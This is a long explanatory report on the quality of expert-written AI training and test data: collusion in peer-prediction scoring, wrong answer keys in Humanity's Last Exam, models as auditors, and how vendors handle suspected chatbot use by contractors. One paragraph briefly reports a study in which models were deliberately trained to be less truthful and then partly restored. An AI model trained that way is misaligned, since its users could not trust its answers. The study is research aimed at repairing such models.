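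A group can also collude by agreeing on a rule for ranking answers. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, study a score that adds one point for each pair of answers that a contributor and a colleague put in the same order and subtracts one for each pair they put in opposite orders. They prove that when the others are honest, an honest ranking gives at least as good a chance of reaching any particular score as any other ranking, so honesty is the best choice even for people who dislike risk. But if everyone ranks the answers in the order they appear on every task, they all get the maximum score without reading anything.

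Chen and colleagues suggest showing each person the answers in a different random order, and perhaps worded differently. People who simply submit the order they were shown then no longer produce matching rankings. In their model, the only other strategy that pays as well as honesty is for everyone to reverse their honest ranking. But the model assumes that people's impressions are related only through the true quality of the answers.

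Shuffling the order of the answers doesn't prevent a group of raters from always choosing the longer one, and a chatbot will usually prefer the same answer wherever it appears. A buyer that suspects raters are choosing by length can condition on length, just as it would on a model's answer, but it can't condition on a rule it hasn't thought of.

Organising such a group may be getting easier. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) analyses academic reviewers who begin as strangers and agree to favour one another's papers. Open recruitment has made partners easy to find, and language models now make it easy to write a favourable review that can survive scrutiny from other reviewers, which used to be the harder part. Paid contributors don't gain a publication by colluding, but some already meet in private chat groups to exchange advice on avoiding detection.

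No method described here reliably identifies the honest people when most of a group coordinates. Checking agreement then makes the honest minority look careless, and conditioning works only if the buyer can guess what the coordinating people have in common. The buyer needs some answers from outside the group, such as from a few supervised experts.

### Use outside research

No vendor or AI developer seems to have published results from using peer prediction on its own contributors. Liu and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, say the industry usually controls quality by having other experts check the work. Vendors may use agreement scores privately, and they have good reason not to explain them to contributors.

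Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, also applied peer prediction to AI models. They scored a model's answer by how much it helped another model predict other models' answers. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost through deliberately harmful training. The scores can therefore be useful when nobody supplies the correct answers, but the study didn't test them on paid workers who consult the same chatbot.

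A vendor could test the conditioned score on people at modest cost. It could pay 40 accountants to judge the same 200 comparisons under supervision, and tell a randomly chosen half of the accountants to copy an assigned share of their judgments from a chatbot of their choice. The vendor would then know who had copied and how much, which no public dataset of expert comparisons seems to record.

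## Checking whether expert-written questions and answers are correct

A buyer who can't find out how an expert produced an answer key can still check whether the key is right. This catches experts' own mistakes as well as errors copied from a chatbot, but it is expensive because someone competent has to solve each question again. Audits of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 questions by academics and other specialists, show how many wrong answers can get through when reviewers don't re-solve the questions.

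### Solving the question again

The first step is for a second expert to solve the question without seeing the answer key, the author's working or any model's answer. People who see an answer first tend to adopt it, as crowd workers did with GPT-4's labels in a study by Schroeder and colleagues. Reaching the same answer independently is a much stronger check than reading the author's solution and finding it convincing.

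If the two answers differ, each expert reads the other's working, and one of them may find a mistake. If neither does, a third expert decides whether to change the answer key, reword the question or drop the question. Dropping it is usually best when specialists still disagree after hearing each other's arguments, because a model would lose a point for giving an answer that one of them supports.

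When an answer depends on a document, a reviewer has to read the document. One HLE question asked how long a single-dose ampule of medicine stays usable once opened in a sterile environment. The answer key was one hour, and the question's author cited a United States Pharmacopeia standard. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, read the standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials but not to ampules, which staff should use immediately. An independent expert agreed. A reviewer who only checked that the standard exists and mentions one hour would have accepted the original answer.

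One check is to have several models attempt a question after experts have answered it. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all of HLE for the Chinese company Alibaba. They sampled eight attempts at each question from leading models and compared the final answers with the answer key, ignoring differences in format. The results can be interpreted in several ways.

| What the models do | Possible explanations | What the buyer does next |
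|---|---|---|
| Most match the key | The key is right, or the author and the models share an error | Relies on the second expert's answer |
| Strong models agree on another answer | The key is wrong, or the models share a misconception | Asks experts to compare the two solutions |
| The answers are all different | The question is hard, or it leaves out a condition | Asks an expert whether it has a single answer |

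Zhai and colleagues did not let the models decide whether an answer key was correct. If several strong models all gave answers that differed from the key, the question could go back to experts, who looked for a wrong answer in the key or a missing assumption. The team also did not treat agreement between the models and the key as proof that the key was correct.

### How the makers of HLE chose questions

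The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and the data vendor Scale AI created HLE. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes a $500,000 prize pool, which paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

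Each author supplied a question, a short answer, a detailed solution, and their name and affiliation. Before submitting a question, authors had to try it on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the makers encouraged the author to change the question, for example by adding more answer choices.

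The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions that the models had failed to answer correctly went to human reviewers. The reviewers, who had graduate degrees in their fields, scored the questions and suggested improvements. Organisers and expert reviewers then approved the final selection. Scale AI announced 3,000 questions for the first public release, and the public set now has 2,500.

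According to FutureHouse, the makers told reviewers they did not have to verify a solution in full if doing so would take more than five minutes, as it would for most research-level problems. Reviewers mainly checked whether a question followed the guidelines. The makers acknowledged this gap and, after the release, ran a bug bounty inviting the public to report errors.

### Why a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

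A model's answer can differ from the answer key because the model is wrong or because the key is wrong. A filter that keeps only the questions that models fail can't distinguish between these cases.

Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys, and a filter removes every question where the models' answer matches the key. The models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, so the filter removes 760 of those and keeps 190. A model matches a wrong key only if it makes the same mistake as the expert. If that happens 5% of the time, the filter keeps about 48 of the 50 questions with wrong keys. The share of questions with wrong keys therefore rises from 5% to about 20%.

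In general, let e be the share of keys that are wrong before filtering, a the share of correctly keyed questions that the models answer, and m the share of wrong keys that they match. Then

share wrong after filtering = e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

With e and m both at 5%, the result depends on how good the models are.

| Correctly keyed questions that the models answer | Wrong keys after filtering |
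|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 95% | 50% |

The problem therefore gets worse as models improve. In a field where models answer 95% of experts' questions correctly, a question they fail is as likely to have a wrong answer key as to be truly hard.

About 19% of the attempts logged for HLE produced a question that reached reviewers. If every attempt had been a separate question, wrong answer keys in only 3% of them would have been enough to put wrong keys in 15% of the 13,000 that reached reviewers. This calculation is rough because some attempts were probably revisions of a question that a model had already answered. An author who keeps revising a question until the models fail may also stop at a version that the author has got wrong.

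The makers later removed questions that a model could answer only by searching the web, if the answer was easy to find. This was a sensible way to keep the test hard, but it may also have favoured questions with wrong answer keys, because search results are less likely to match a wrong key.

A difficulty filter gives buyers some protection against copied answers. If an author copies an answer from one of the models in the filter, that model will usually give the same answer again, and the filter will reject the question. Copied errors can still get through if they come from a model outside the filter.

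The best time for a second expert to solve the questions is after filtering. In the example, the buyer then pays for 238 second solutions instead of 1,000, and the remaining questions are the ones most likely to have wrong answer keys.

### FutureHouse's audit and the makers' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse reported that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI-backed analysis and released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

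FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models get wrong, which it thought had led to trick questions that confused even the people who wrote and reviewed them. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of it. Theory predicts that it would be a solid rather than a gas, and some researchers doubt that it is unreactive enough to count as noble.

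The makers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. They argued that these questions need several reviewers, because one sometimes knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. They also pointed out that some answers come from the question writers' own experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

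The makers are right that one expert's objection doesn't prove an answer wrong. Asking for the best available option is also reasonable if the question makes this clear. The argument about authors' own experiments is weaker, because if nobody else can check an answer, a reviewer can't tell whether the author discovered something or made a mistake. Even by the lower figure, experts disputed 18% of the answers.

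The makers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole test. They had students from top American universities solve 200 questions in full, then discussed each apparent error with the students and the question authors until everyone agreed. The audit revealed common weaknesses, such as open-ended questions, answers that depended on rounding, and questions from authors whose submissions reviewers seldom accepted. The makers removed or revised similar questions, then repeated the audit on 200 new ones to produce the final estimate.

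With a sample of 200, the true rate could be from about 11% to 21%. The students may have lacked the specialist knowledge for some questions, which would make the estimate too high. But the authors helped settle the disagreements and had a reason to defend their answers, which would make it too low.

If 15% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes will score about 85%. This hardly mattered for the models in the original paper, such as GPT-4o, which scored 2.7%, but it matters much more when comparing models that score close to 85%.

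### Rechecking all 2,500 questions

Zhai and colleagues first had outside experts judge each question, answer and solution separately, and had models attempt the question. Internal reviewers then weighed both kinds of evidence. They kept a question unchanged only if they had positive evidence that the question and answer were sound; finding no fault was not enough. This left 668 verified questions.

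In the second stage, two teams of experts independently repaired the questions that seemed fixable, without changing what each was meant to test. Models proposed further repairs, and other experts chose among the repairs or combined them to produce the final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are labelled uncertain, with a note on why and what expertise is needed to resolve the doubt.

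Some of the 1,143 questions needed changes only to the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so not all of them had wrong keys. But where Zhai and colleagues found a fault in an answer, it was usually a plain error (97% of such cases in biology and medicine, and 89% in mathematics). One medical key gave the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of the damage behind a complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. One mathematical formula looked plausible but failed when the reviewers worked out small cases, an easy check that the author could have done too.

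The revisions raised models' average scores by 7 to 10 percentage points over the whole test, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer changed. The table shows results on text-only questions for six of the models. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised | Unchanged questions |
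|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 14% | 48% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% | 24% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall, which implies that about 26% of the scored questions had changed. The other models' gains imply a similar share. The six models kept the same ranking, but some gaps shrank. For example, Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from seven points to five.

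The revised questions were surprisingly easy for the models. Grok scored 43% on them and about 24% on the unchanged ones. The difficulty filter could explain this. HLE accepted a question only if earlier models' answers didn't match its key, so an easy question could get in if its key was wrong. Most models can answer such a question correctly, so they get credit for it once the key is fixed.

Two other explanations are less flattering. The unchanged questions include many of the uncertain ones, and wrong answer keys among those would lower every model's score. Some of the repairs also came from models, so the experts may have changed some keys to match models' usual answers. Experts who have seen no model output could check this by solving a random sample of the revised questions.

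Alibaba also had a commercial interest, since its own Qwen models were among those tested. One of them, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, gained between eight and nine points, in line with the other models, so the revisions don't seem to have favoured it.

The makers of HLE have also released a refined version called HLE-Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks models, now treats the original HLE as a legacy test and gives HLE-Diamond a tenth of the weight in its main index. Scores on a smaller test are less precise. With 1,000 questions, chance can move a score of 70% by about 2.8 points either way, compared with 1.8 points with 2,500 questions. This small loss of precision is worth accepting if the smaller test leaves out most of the questions with wrong answer keys.

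### AI as an auditor

Models can find errors that experts have missed. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, a typical one of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of these were initially marked wrong, but when the researchers rechecked them, they found that the errors were in the human solutions.

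A second physicist might need a whole day to solve such a problem. PYMNTS listed a rate of $170 an hour for condensed matter physicists, so eight hours would cost $1,360, far more than a model's attempt. A buyer can therefore have a model attempt every question and pay experts to examine only those where the model's answer differs from the question writer's.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answer keys are wrong. The model repeats the author's error on 15 of them and disagrees with the other 85. It also gets 45 of the 900 correctly keyed questions wrong. Experts then have to solve only the 130 questions where the model and the key disagree, instead of all 1,000. At two hours each and $170 an hour, this costs $44,200 instead of $340,000. If the experts resolve all 130 correctly, the 15 errors the model shares with the authors remain.

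Those shared errors matter more when the people involved also use the model. Two independent reviewers who each miss 20% of errors will together miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If both instead accept the verdicts of a model that misses 15%, they will together miss at least 15%.

| Who checks the key | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| One unaided expert | 20% |
| Two unaided experts | 4% |
| Two experts who accept the same model's verdict | At least 15% |
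| One unaided expert and one model | 3% |

Consulting the model lowers each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 15%, but the pair now misses nearly four times as many errors. A vendor that evaluates its reviewers individually would see only the improvement. The best combination is an unaided expert and a model, as long as the expert answers first and the buyer investigates every disagreement. The 3% and 4% figures are optimistic because they assume that misses are independent, and in practice a subtle mistake is hard for everyone to see.

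The ampule question shows how one error could pass every check. FutureHouse found that AI research tools, which search the web and write a report, often repeat the one-hour answer. It suspects the tools misread a slide in a presentation on a Californian government website. If the author, the reviewer and the auditor all consulted such a tool, they would probably all answer "one hour", and the record would show three people in agreement.

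A model is least useful for auditing an answer key that it supplied itself. If 40 of the 100 wrong keys came from the model that the buyer uses for the audit, that model will probably repeat nearly all of those errors, so the audit will miss about 49 wrong keys instead of 15. The test will then partly measure agreement with that model. Auditing with another company's model should help, although models from different companies also share some mistakes.

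A model's confidence may help a buyer decide which questions to recheck. When Zhai and colleagues repaired questions with faulty wording, the models' stated confidence in their answers rose by about two to 11 points on average. This change is too small to identify a faulty question by itself, but experts could give priority to questions on which several models are unusually unsure.

### When the automatic check says yes

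An automatic check can pass far more questions than experts would. In *VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote mathematics questions for the final year of school in Vietnam. The same model, with different instructions, then checked each question and its solution. A question had to pass three checks in a row, and the model could revise it up to three times after a failure.

The checks sometimes worked well. One question asked where a curve had a slope of −3. The verifier found two valid answers, 4 and −4, but the answer key listed only −4. The model then added to the question the condition that x must be negative.

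The researchers ran the system on 50 requirements with each of two small models, and it accepted 47 drafts (94%) both times. Mathematics teachers who didn't know which model had written the questions approved only about 56% of those they reviewed.

Most of this gap comes from questions that were mathematically correct but failed another requirement. The teachers judged about 94% to 95% of the questions mathematically correct, but a question also had to match the syllabus and score at least four out of five for both level and clarity. The verifier was supposed to check the level too, so its standard seems to have differed from the teachers'. Of the 32 faults the teachers marked, 14 were invalid problem statements and only two were wrong answers. If a model accepts 94% of a batch, a buyer can't conclude from this that 94% is ready to use.

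The teachers' judgements weren't perfect either. In one multiple-choice question about a plane in space, option A was 5x − 2y − 3z = 0 and option C was −5x + 2y + 3z = 0. Multiplying one equation by −1 gives the other, so both options describe the same plane and were correct, but the key listed only A. Two reviewers rated the question mathematically correct, although it failed on clarity. Reviewers who work through every option are more likely to notice a second correct answer than those who only follow the official solution.

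The gap may be smaller or larger for expert-written questions. The questions in VeriMath were school exercises written by models much weaker than the best available in 2026. A different verifier model might also have caught more of the writer's mistakes.

### How many questions to check

A buyer who can't afford a second solution for every question can check a random sample. If a share p of the answer keys is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 60 questions and an error rate of 4.9%, that chance is about 5%. A sample of 60 with no errors is therefore still compatible with an error rate of about 5%, or nearly 100 wrong keys in an order of 2,000.

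| Questions checked without finding an error | Error rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If reviewers find no errors in a sample, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of questions checked. This assumes that they catch every error. If they miss one in five, the upper limit for a sample of 60 rises from 5% to about 6%.

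Before the audit, the buyer and the vendor can agree on how many errors are acceptable. Suppose the buyer wants to accept batches with 2% wrong answer keys and reject those with 10%. It could check a sample of 100 questions and reject the batch if five or more have wrong keys. This rule would wrongly reject about 5% of the good batches and wrongly accept about 2% of the bad ones. With a sample of only 20, rejecting every batch with an error in the sample would wrongly reject about a third of the good batches and still accept about 12% of the bad ones.

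The buyer has to choose the sample at random from everything delivered. It can also check suspicious questions, such as those by authors with many rejected submissions or those where strong models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key. This is a good way to find errors but a poor way to estimate how common they are, because the buyer picked questions it expected to be wrong. It is also useful to check a random sample of the questions where the model agreed with the answer key, since any errors the model and the key share will be among those questions.

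After the vendor makes repairs, the buyer needs to check a new sample, as *Humanity's Last Exam* recognises. The vendor will have corrected the errors in the old sample, so rechecking it would show that those questions were fixed but not whether the rest are correct.

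## What to do when AI use is suspected

Removing an expert for suspected AI use should require more proof than replacing the flagged rubric. If there is a 45% chance that an accountant had a chatbot write a $240 rubric, replacing it is worthwhile if a chatbot-written rubric would cost the buyer more than about $530 ($240 / 0.45). Removing accountants on the same evidence would punish honest people more often than dishonest ones.

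### What one flag proves

Even a fairly good check can produce odds like these. Suppose a buyer runs one on 10,000 items, and it catches 80% of the AI-assisted items and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | If 1% of items are assisted | If 10% are assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted items flagged | 80 | 800 |
| Unassisted items flagged | 99 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 45% | 90% |

The 1% is also the rate of ChatGPT assistance that Sehgal and colleagues observed among crowd workers on Prolific. The rate among paid experts could be much higher or lower, so before acting on a flag, a buyer should work out how likely it is to be correct at several plausible rates.

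False flags also add up. With this check, an honest contributor who submits 20 items has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once, so a vendor that removed people after a single flag would lose nearly a fifth of its honest contributors by their twentieth item.

### Pooling evidence by contributor

Several flags on one person are much stronger evidence than one flag. An honest contributor has about a 0.1% chance of getting three or more flags in 20 items, while someone who uses AI on half of their items has over a 99% chance. If 50 of 1,000 contributors use AI that heavily and the other 950 never do, a three-flag rule will pick out nearly all of the 50 and about one honest person. Since a few workers account for most AI use on Prolific, this rule could find much of it.

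Detecting lighter AI use requires a longer record. Someone who uses AI on a tenth of their work has only a 26% chance of getting at least three flags in 20 items. With 100 items and a threshold of six flags, their chance of reaching the threshold rises to 89%, while an honest contributor's chance is about 0.05%.

These figures assume that false flags fall on honest people at random. Suppose instead that they all fall on a tenth of the honest contributors, and that the check flags 10% of those people's work. The overall false positive rate is still 1%, but each of these people now has a 32% chance of at least three flags in 20 items. Among the 950 honest contributors, the three-flag rule would pick out about 31 people instead of one. People who write in a second language may be in this position, because some detectors do worse on their short texts. People who use AI to translate or polish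 their work with the buyer's permission may be too. More flags from the same detector are weak evidence against anyone in this group, because their ordinary writing also triggers it.

Pooling evidence also assumes that one person did all the work. AlgorithmWatch found traders offering accounts on Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific, so 20 items from one account may come from two people. If the flags all begin in the same week, someone else may have taken over the account.

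Even rare errors affect many people on a large platform. Outlier has 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026), so wrongly flagging one honest worker in 1,000 could affect about 900 people.

### From suspicion to decision

Before accusing a contributor of using AI, the vendor should look for evidence that doesn't depend on writing style, such as the draft's editing history or the contributor's answers to trap questions. A text detector and an experienced reader both judge style, so they can make the same mistake about the same writer.

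The contributor should then have a chance to explain, because the same record can have different causes. Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), published by The Verge and New York Magazine, describes two contractors who turned off Insightful, a program that monitored their computers. One was a retail expert writing requests that AI models would fail. Her target time had fallen from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She asked Copilot and ChatGPT for help, then had another chatbot make her request sound more human. The other, Chris, was a television producer who turned the program off while reading instructions so that he would appear faster. If he ran over the target time, he kept working for free, because colleagues who admitted running over had disappeared from the project. Both records would have shown missing time, but only the retail expert had used AI. A vendor that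 asked them would also have learned that its deadlines were part of the problem.

If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the vendor can pay the contributor to do similar work under observation, then run the same detector on the supervised writing. This is more useful than only checking whether the contributor can do the work, since a competent accountant can still paste in a chatbot's answers when unsupervised. For example, if the detector flagged 40% of someone's submitted comments because of their natural style, there would be only about a 0.6% chance of it flagging none of ten supervised comments of similar length. If it flags four of the ten, the original flags were probably false.

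Someone who didn't raise the suspicion should decide the case and write down the reasons. A contributor who misread an unclear rule may need only a warning, while one who repeatedly hid AI use has given the vendor good reason to remove them. In either case, the vendor should pay for undisputed work. A different person should hear any appeal by a fixed date and be able to restore both access and pay.

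European data protection law requires parts of this procedure when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone. Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025), a law firm's review of court rulings, explains that when such a decision is based on a contract or explicit consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. People can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved". A vendor that automatically closes European contributors' accounts after three flags could therefore have legal as well as statistical reasons to let a person decide instead.

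### Whether to reveal the evidence

Some projects, such as OpenAI's, keep the evidence secret from contributors, because someone who learns that they were caught by pasting a block of text will type it out next time. Secrecy matters most for trap questions and hidden phrases, which are useless once contributors know about them.

But experts can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is. A lawyer who learns that the vendor is suspicious of an 800-word block she pasted can produce the Word file she wrote it in. Secrecy also keeps the vendor from learning that a check is bad, because the people best placed to expose a mistake never hear about it. And many of the signs are already known, as shown by the trainer who told a chatbot to avoid em dashes.

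A vendor can give an accused expert enough information for a defence by naming the disputed items and the type of evidence, such as pasted text or repeated agreement with a particular model. It need not disclose the detector's threshold or which questions were traps, but the person who hears the appeal should see these too. If a case depends entirely on trap questions, the vendor can reveal a few of them and stop using those, since writing replacements is a small burden compared with wrongly ending someone's job.

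### Removals and lawsuits at data vendors

Public accounts of removals rarely describe anything like this procedure. Dzieza reports that workers on DataAnnotation, Surge AI's platform, regularly find their dashboards empty one day and never learn why, which they call "the dash of death." A Texan with a master's degree in divinity, who had been teaching voice models to respond with suitable feeling, found that the support button had stopped working too. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026) reports similarly opaque dismissals at Uber's AI-training business.

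Briefly's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding* relays a Business Insider report on five contractors whose accounts Handshake suspended without warning, four of whom were not paid for their work. Handshake told one contractor that they had broken at least one of three requirements, which covered credentials, working from outside the United States, and taking three to four times longer than the benchmark. None of the requirements concerned AI use. McCormack Law Firm's *Locked Out of Work and Left Unpaid* adds that support staff told some workers the decisions were final. In another case, a contractor reportedly received the withheld money, so at least one of these disputes could be resolved in a worker's favor.

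The clearest evidence of mistaken bans comes from Scale AI's exposed files, which listed some contractors as "mistakenly banned". According to TechRepublic, the files had titles such as "Good and Bad Folks" and "move all cheating taskers", and anyone with the link could edit some of them. Accusations in a file that strangers can edit are poor evidence. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing.

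Scale's platform Outlier has a way to appeal, but it isn't prominent. Outlier's *Reddit Escalations*, an online form, tells people with deactivated accounts to email support, wait four days and then submit their ticket number and Reddit username. *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors*, a petition, claims that hundreds of contractors lost their accounts and earnings with no explanation and no appeal. The form contradicts the last part of that claim, but contributors who don't use Reddit may never find it.

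Workers who lose access to their accounts can also lose money they have already earned. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work* describes workers on Mechanical Turk who couldn't withdraw their balances or get the information they needed for their taxes. Vendors could avoid this by blocking new tasks while leaving the payment page open.

None of these cases establishes that a vendor removed an honest expert over a false accusation of AI use. Without the vendor's reasons or records, neither the worker nor an outsider can tell whether that happened.

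The main lawsuits concern pay and employment status instead. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that it had misclassified Californian contributors as independent contractors. A court has given the settlement preliminary approval, and Scale denies liability. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports a suit making a similar claim on behalf of more than 30,000 workers at another supplier of AI trainers.

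These cases still affect how vendors can look for AI use. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things, including that the worker is free from its control. The complaint against Scale cited software that took periodic screenshots of contributors' computers as evidence of control. A vendor that closely monitors its contractors to catch AI use may therefore find it harder to argue that they are not employees.

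### How researchers have handled it

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* reports a survey of 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, that ended in March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen AI-generated ones. They could give more than one response when asked what they did about it.

| Response | Share of the 44 researchers |
|---|---|
| Excluded the items | 57% |
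| Kept them with a label | 27% |
| Set them aside for separate analysis | 25% |
| Kept them without special treatment | 14% |
| Rejected the submissions | 39% |
| Blocked the workers | 39% |
| Withheld payment | 16% |
| Confronted the workers | 16% |
| Took no action against the workers | 30% |

Of the 44, 17 blocked a worker but only seven confronted one, so at least ten blocked someone without reporting that they had confronted them. The evidence was also often weak. Twenty-eight mentioned an AI-like style and 28 mentioned unusual speed, but only five had used an automated detector.

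These researchers used crowd workers for small tasks, where a hearing could cost more than the answer. A vendor that may end an accountant's long-term, well-paid work has much less excuse for not holding one. The survey probably attracted people who already saw AI use as a problem, so the 44% may be higher than the rate among researchers generally. However, the rate was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so newer researchers may have missed some cases.

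### Deleting, labelling, redoing or down-weighting

Deleting suspect items, the most common choice in the survey, removes the obvious cases of AI use but leaves less obvious ones. Suppose contributors used AI on 200 of 2,000 rubrics, pasting 100 in unchanged and rewording the other 100. A detector catches 95 of the unchanged rubrics and 30 of the reworded ones, and wrongly flags 18 of the 1,800 written without AI. Deleting all 143 flagged rubrics lowers the AI-assisted share from 10% to 4%, but 70 of the 75 assisted rubrics that remain are reworded ones. Their criteria were still chosen by the model, although the buyer wanted an accountant to choose them.

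Once the buyer has deleted everything a detector flags, running the same detector again would find nothing, even if some AI-written rubrics remain. To measure how many remain, the buyer needs a different method, such as examining the work records for a random sample of the rubrics the buyer kept.

Deleting suspect comparisons can also introduce bias. Suppose an honest physician agrees with a popular chatbot on 70% of comparisons. If a buyer suspected copying and deleted every choice that matched the chatbot's, it would keep only the 30% on which the two disagreed, and the reward model would learn to prefer the responses the chatbot ranks lower. It is safer to either keep all of a suspected contributor's comparisons or drop them all.

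Labelling keeps the suspect items in the dataset but marks them, ideally with the evidence and the date of the check. A buyer can then train one reward model with the suspect items and one without, and compare the results. The survey recommends a similar comparison for research data, and also that researchers publish their rules for excluding answers. Sometimes the difference will be small. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI assistance on 10% of responses reduced the measured effect of an experimental treatment from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. The risk of labelling is that someone later copies the dataset and ignores the labels.

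Redoing the work costs more but replaces what the buyer lost. At $240 each, new versions of the 143 flagged rubrics would cost $34,320, or about 7% of the original order. A different expert should write them, preferably under supervision. The buyer can then compare the old and new versions to see how many important criteria the old ones missed. Redoing is the best choice for answer keys and gold questions, because an error in one affects every model or contributor that the buyer tests with it.

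Down-weighting keeps suspect items but gives them less influence in training. If contributors copied a share c of the comparisons and the buyer gives those comparisons a weight w, between 0 and 1, the share of influence that comes from copies is

wc / (wc + 1 − c)

In the earlier example of six equally productive physicians, one of whom copied every choice, c was one-sixth and the physicians' 52% preference for short answers fell to 50%. Giving the copier's choices half weight raises the preference only to 50.9%, and giving them one-tenth weight raises it to 51.8%. Down-weighting is a reasonable compromise while the vendor investigates, because a suspected physician who turns out to be honest still has some influence on the result. Once the vendor has confirmed the copying, a weight of zero is better. Down-weighting makes little sense for an answer key, because giving a wrong answer less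 weight doesn't correct it.

### Re-examining a contributor's earlier work

A confirmed case of AI use, unlike a single flag, usually justifies rechecking everything the contributor has delivered, because that person probably uses AI heavily. The buyer can start by checking 20 random items from the same contributor. If a thorough check finds no AI use in any of them, the contributor could still have used it on up to about 14% of their work, which may be tolerable for comparisons but not for an answer key.

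Knowing when the problem began can narrow the search. The retail expert turned to chatbots after her deadline became shorter, so her earlier prompts are less suspect. If an account changed hands, the work from before the change may be sound.

A suspected contributor's AI use may also have damaged other people's work. A contributor who reviewed rubrics may have approved them on a chatbot's advice, and one who wrote gold questions may have caused honest colleagues to fail. The buyer can't find the affected items unless each one has a record of who wrote it, who reviewed it and when.

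### What a buyer should be able to see

A vendor could provide most of the necessary information in a short note with each delivery. For example:

> Batch 14 contains 500 rubrics by 31 contributors. Each rubric carries codes for its author and reviewer, which stay the same across projects. Contributors could use search engines but not AI drafts (full rule attached). We ran a text detector on every rubric, and it flagged 19, by eight contributors. After hearing from them, we replaced 11 of the rubrics, cleared the other eight and removed two contributors. In tests, the detector caught 40 of 50 AI-written rubrics and wrongly flagged 2 of 200 written under supervision. We have not tested it on translated text. You may choose any 50 rubrics for your own audit.

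The buyer can use these numbers to estimate how many AI-assisted rubrics remain. The detector flagged 3.8% of the rubrics. It catches 80% of AI-assisted rubrics and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so the estimated true share is (0.038 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 3.5%, which is about 18 rubrics. The vendor replaced only 11, so about seven AI-assisted ones may remain. About three of them would be among the eight that the vendor cleared, and about four among those that the detector never flagged. This is only a rough estimate because the numbers are so small, but the buyer has reason to include the cleared rubrics in its audit.

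A removal count means little without the test results, because a vendor that reports no removals may have excellent contributors or a detector that catches nothing. The contributor codes matter just as much, because the buyer needs them to pool flags by person and trace a confirmed copier's other work. Academic projects have been open about both removals and contributors. ICML published how many reviews and reviewers it had caught, and Humanity's Last Exam recorded an author for every question.

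The buyer doesn't need contributors' names or screenshots to look into suspected AI use. A class action accuses Mercor of monitoring its contractors' computers and sharing the data with clients, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Sharing summary figures, and codes in place of names, carries less risk of such a complaint, and an auditor can inspect a sample of the underlying records at the vendor.

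A vendor will be reluctant to report problems if every reported case costs it money. To encourage reporting, the contract can let the vendor replace AI-assisted items without penalty if it finds and reports them itself, and charge it more for those that the buyer's audit finds.
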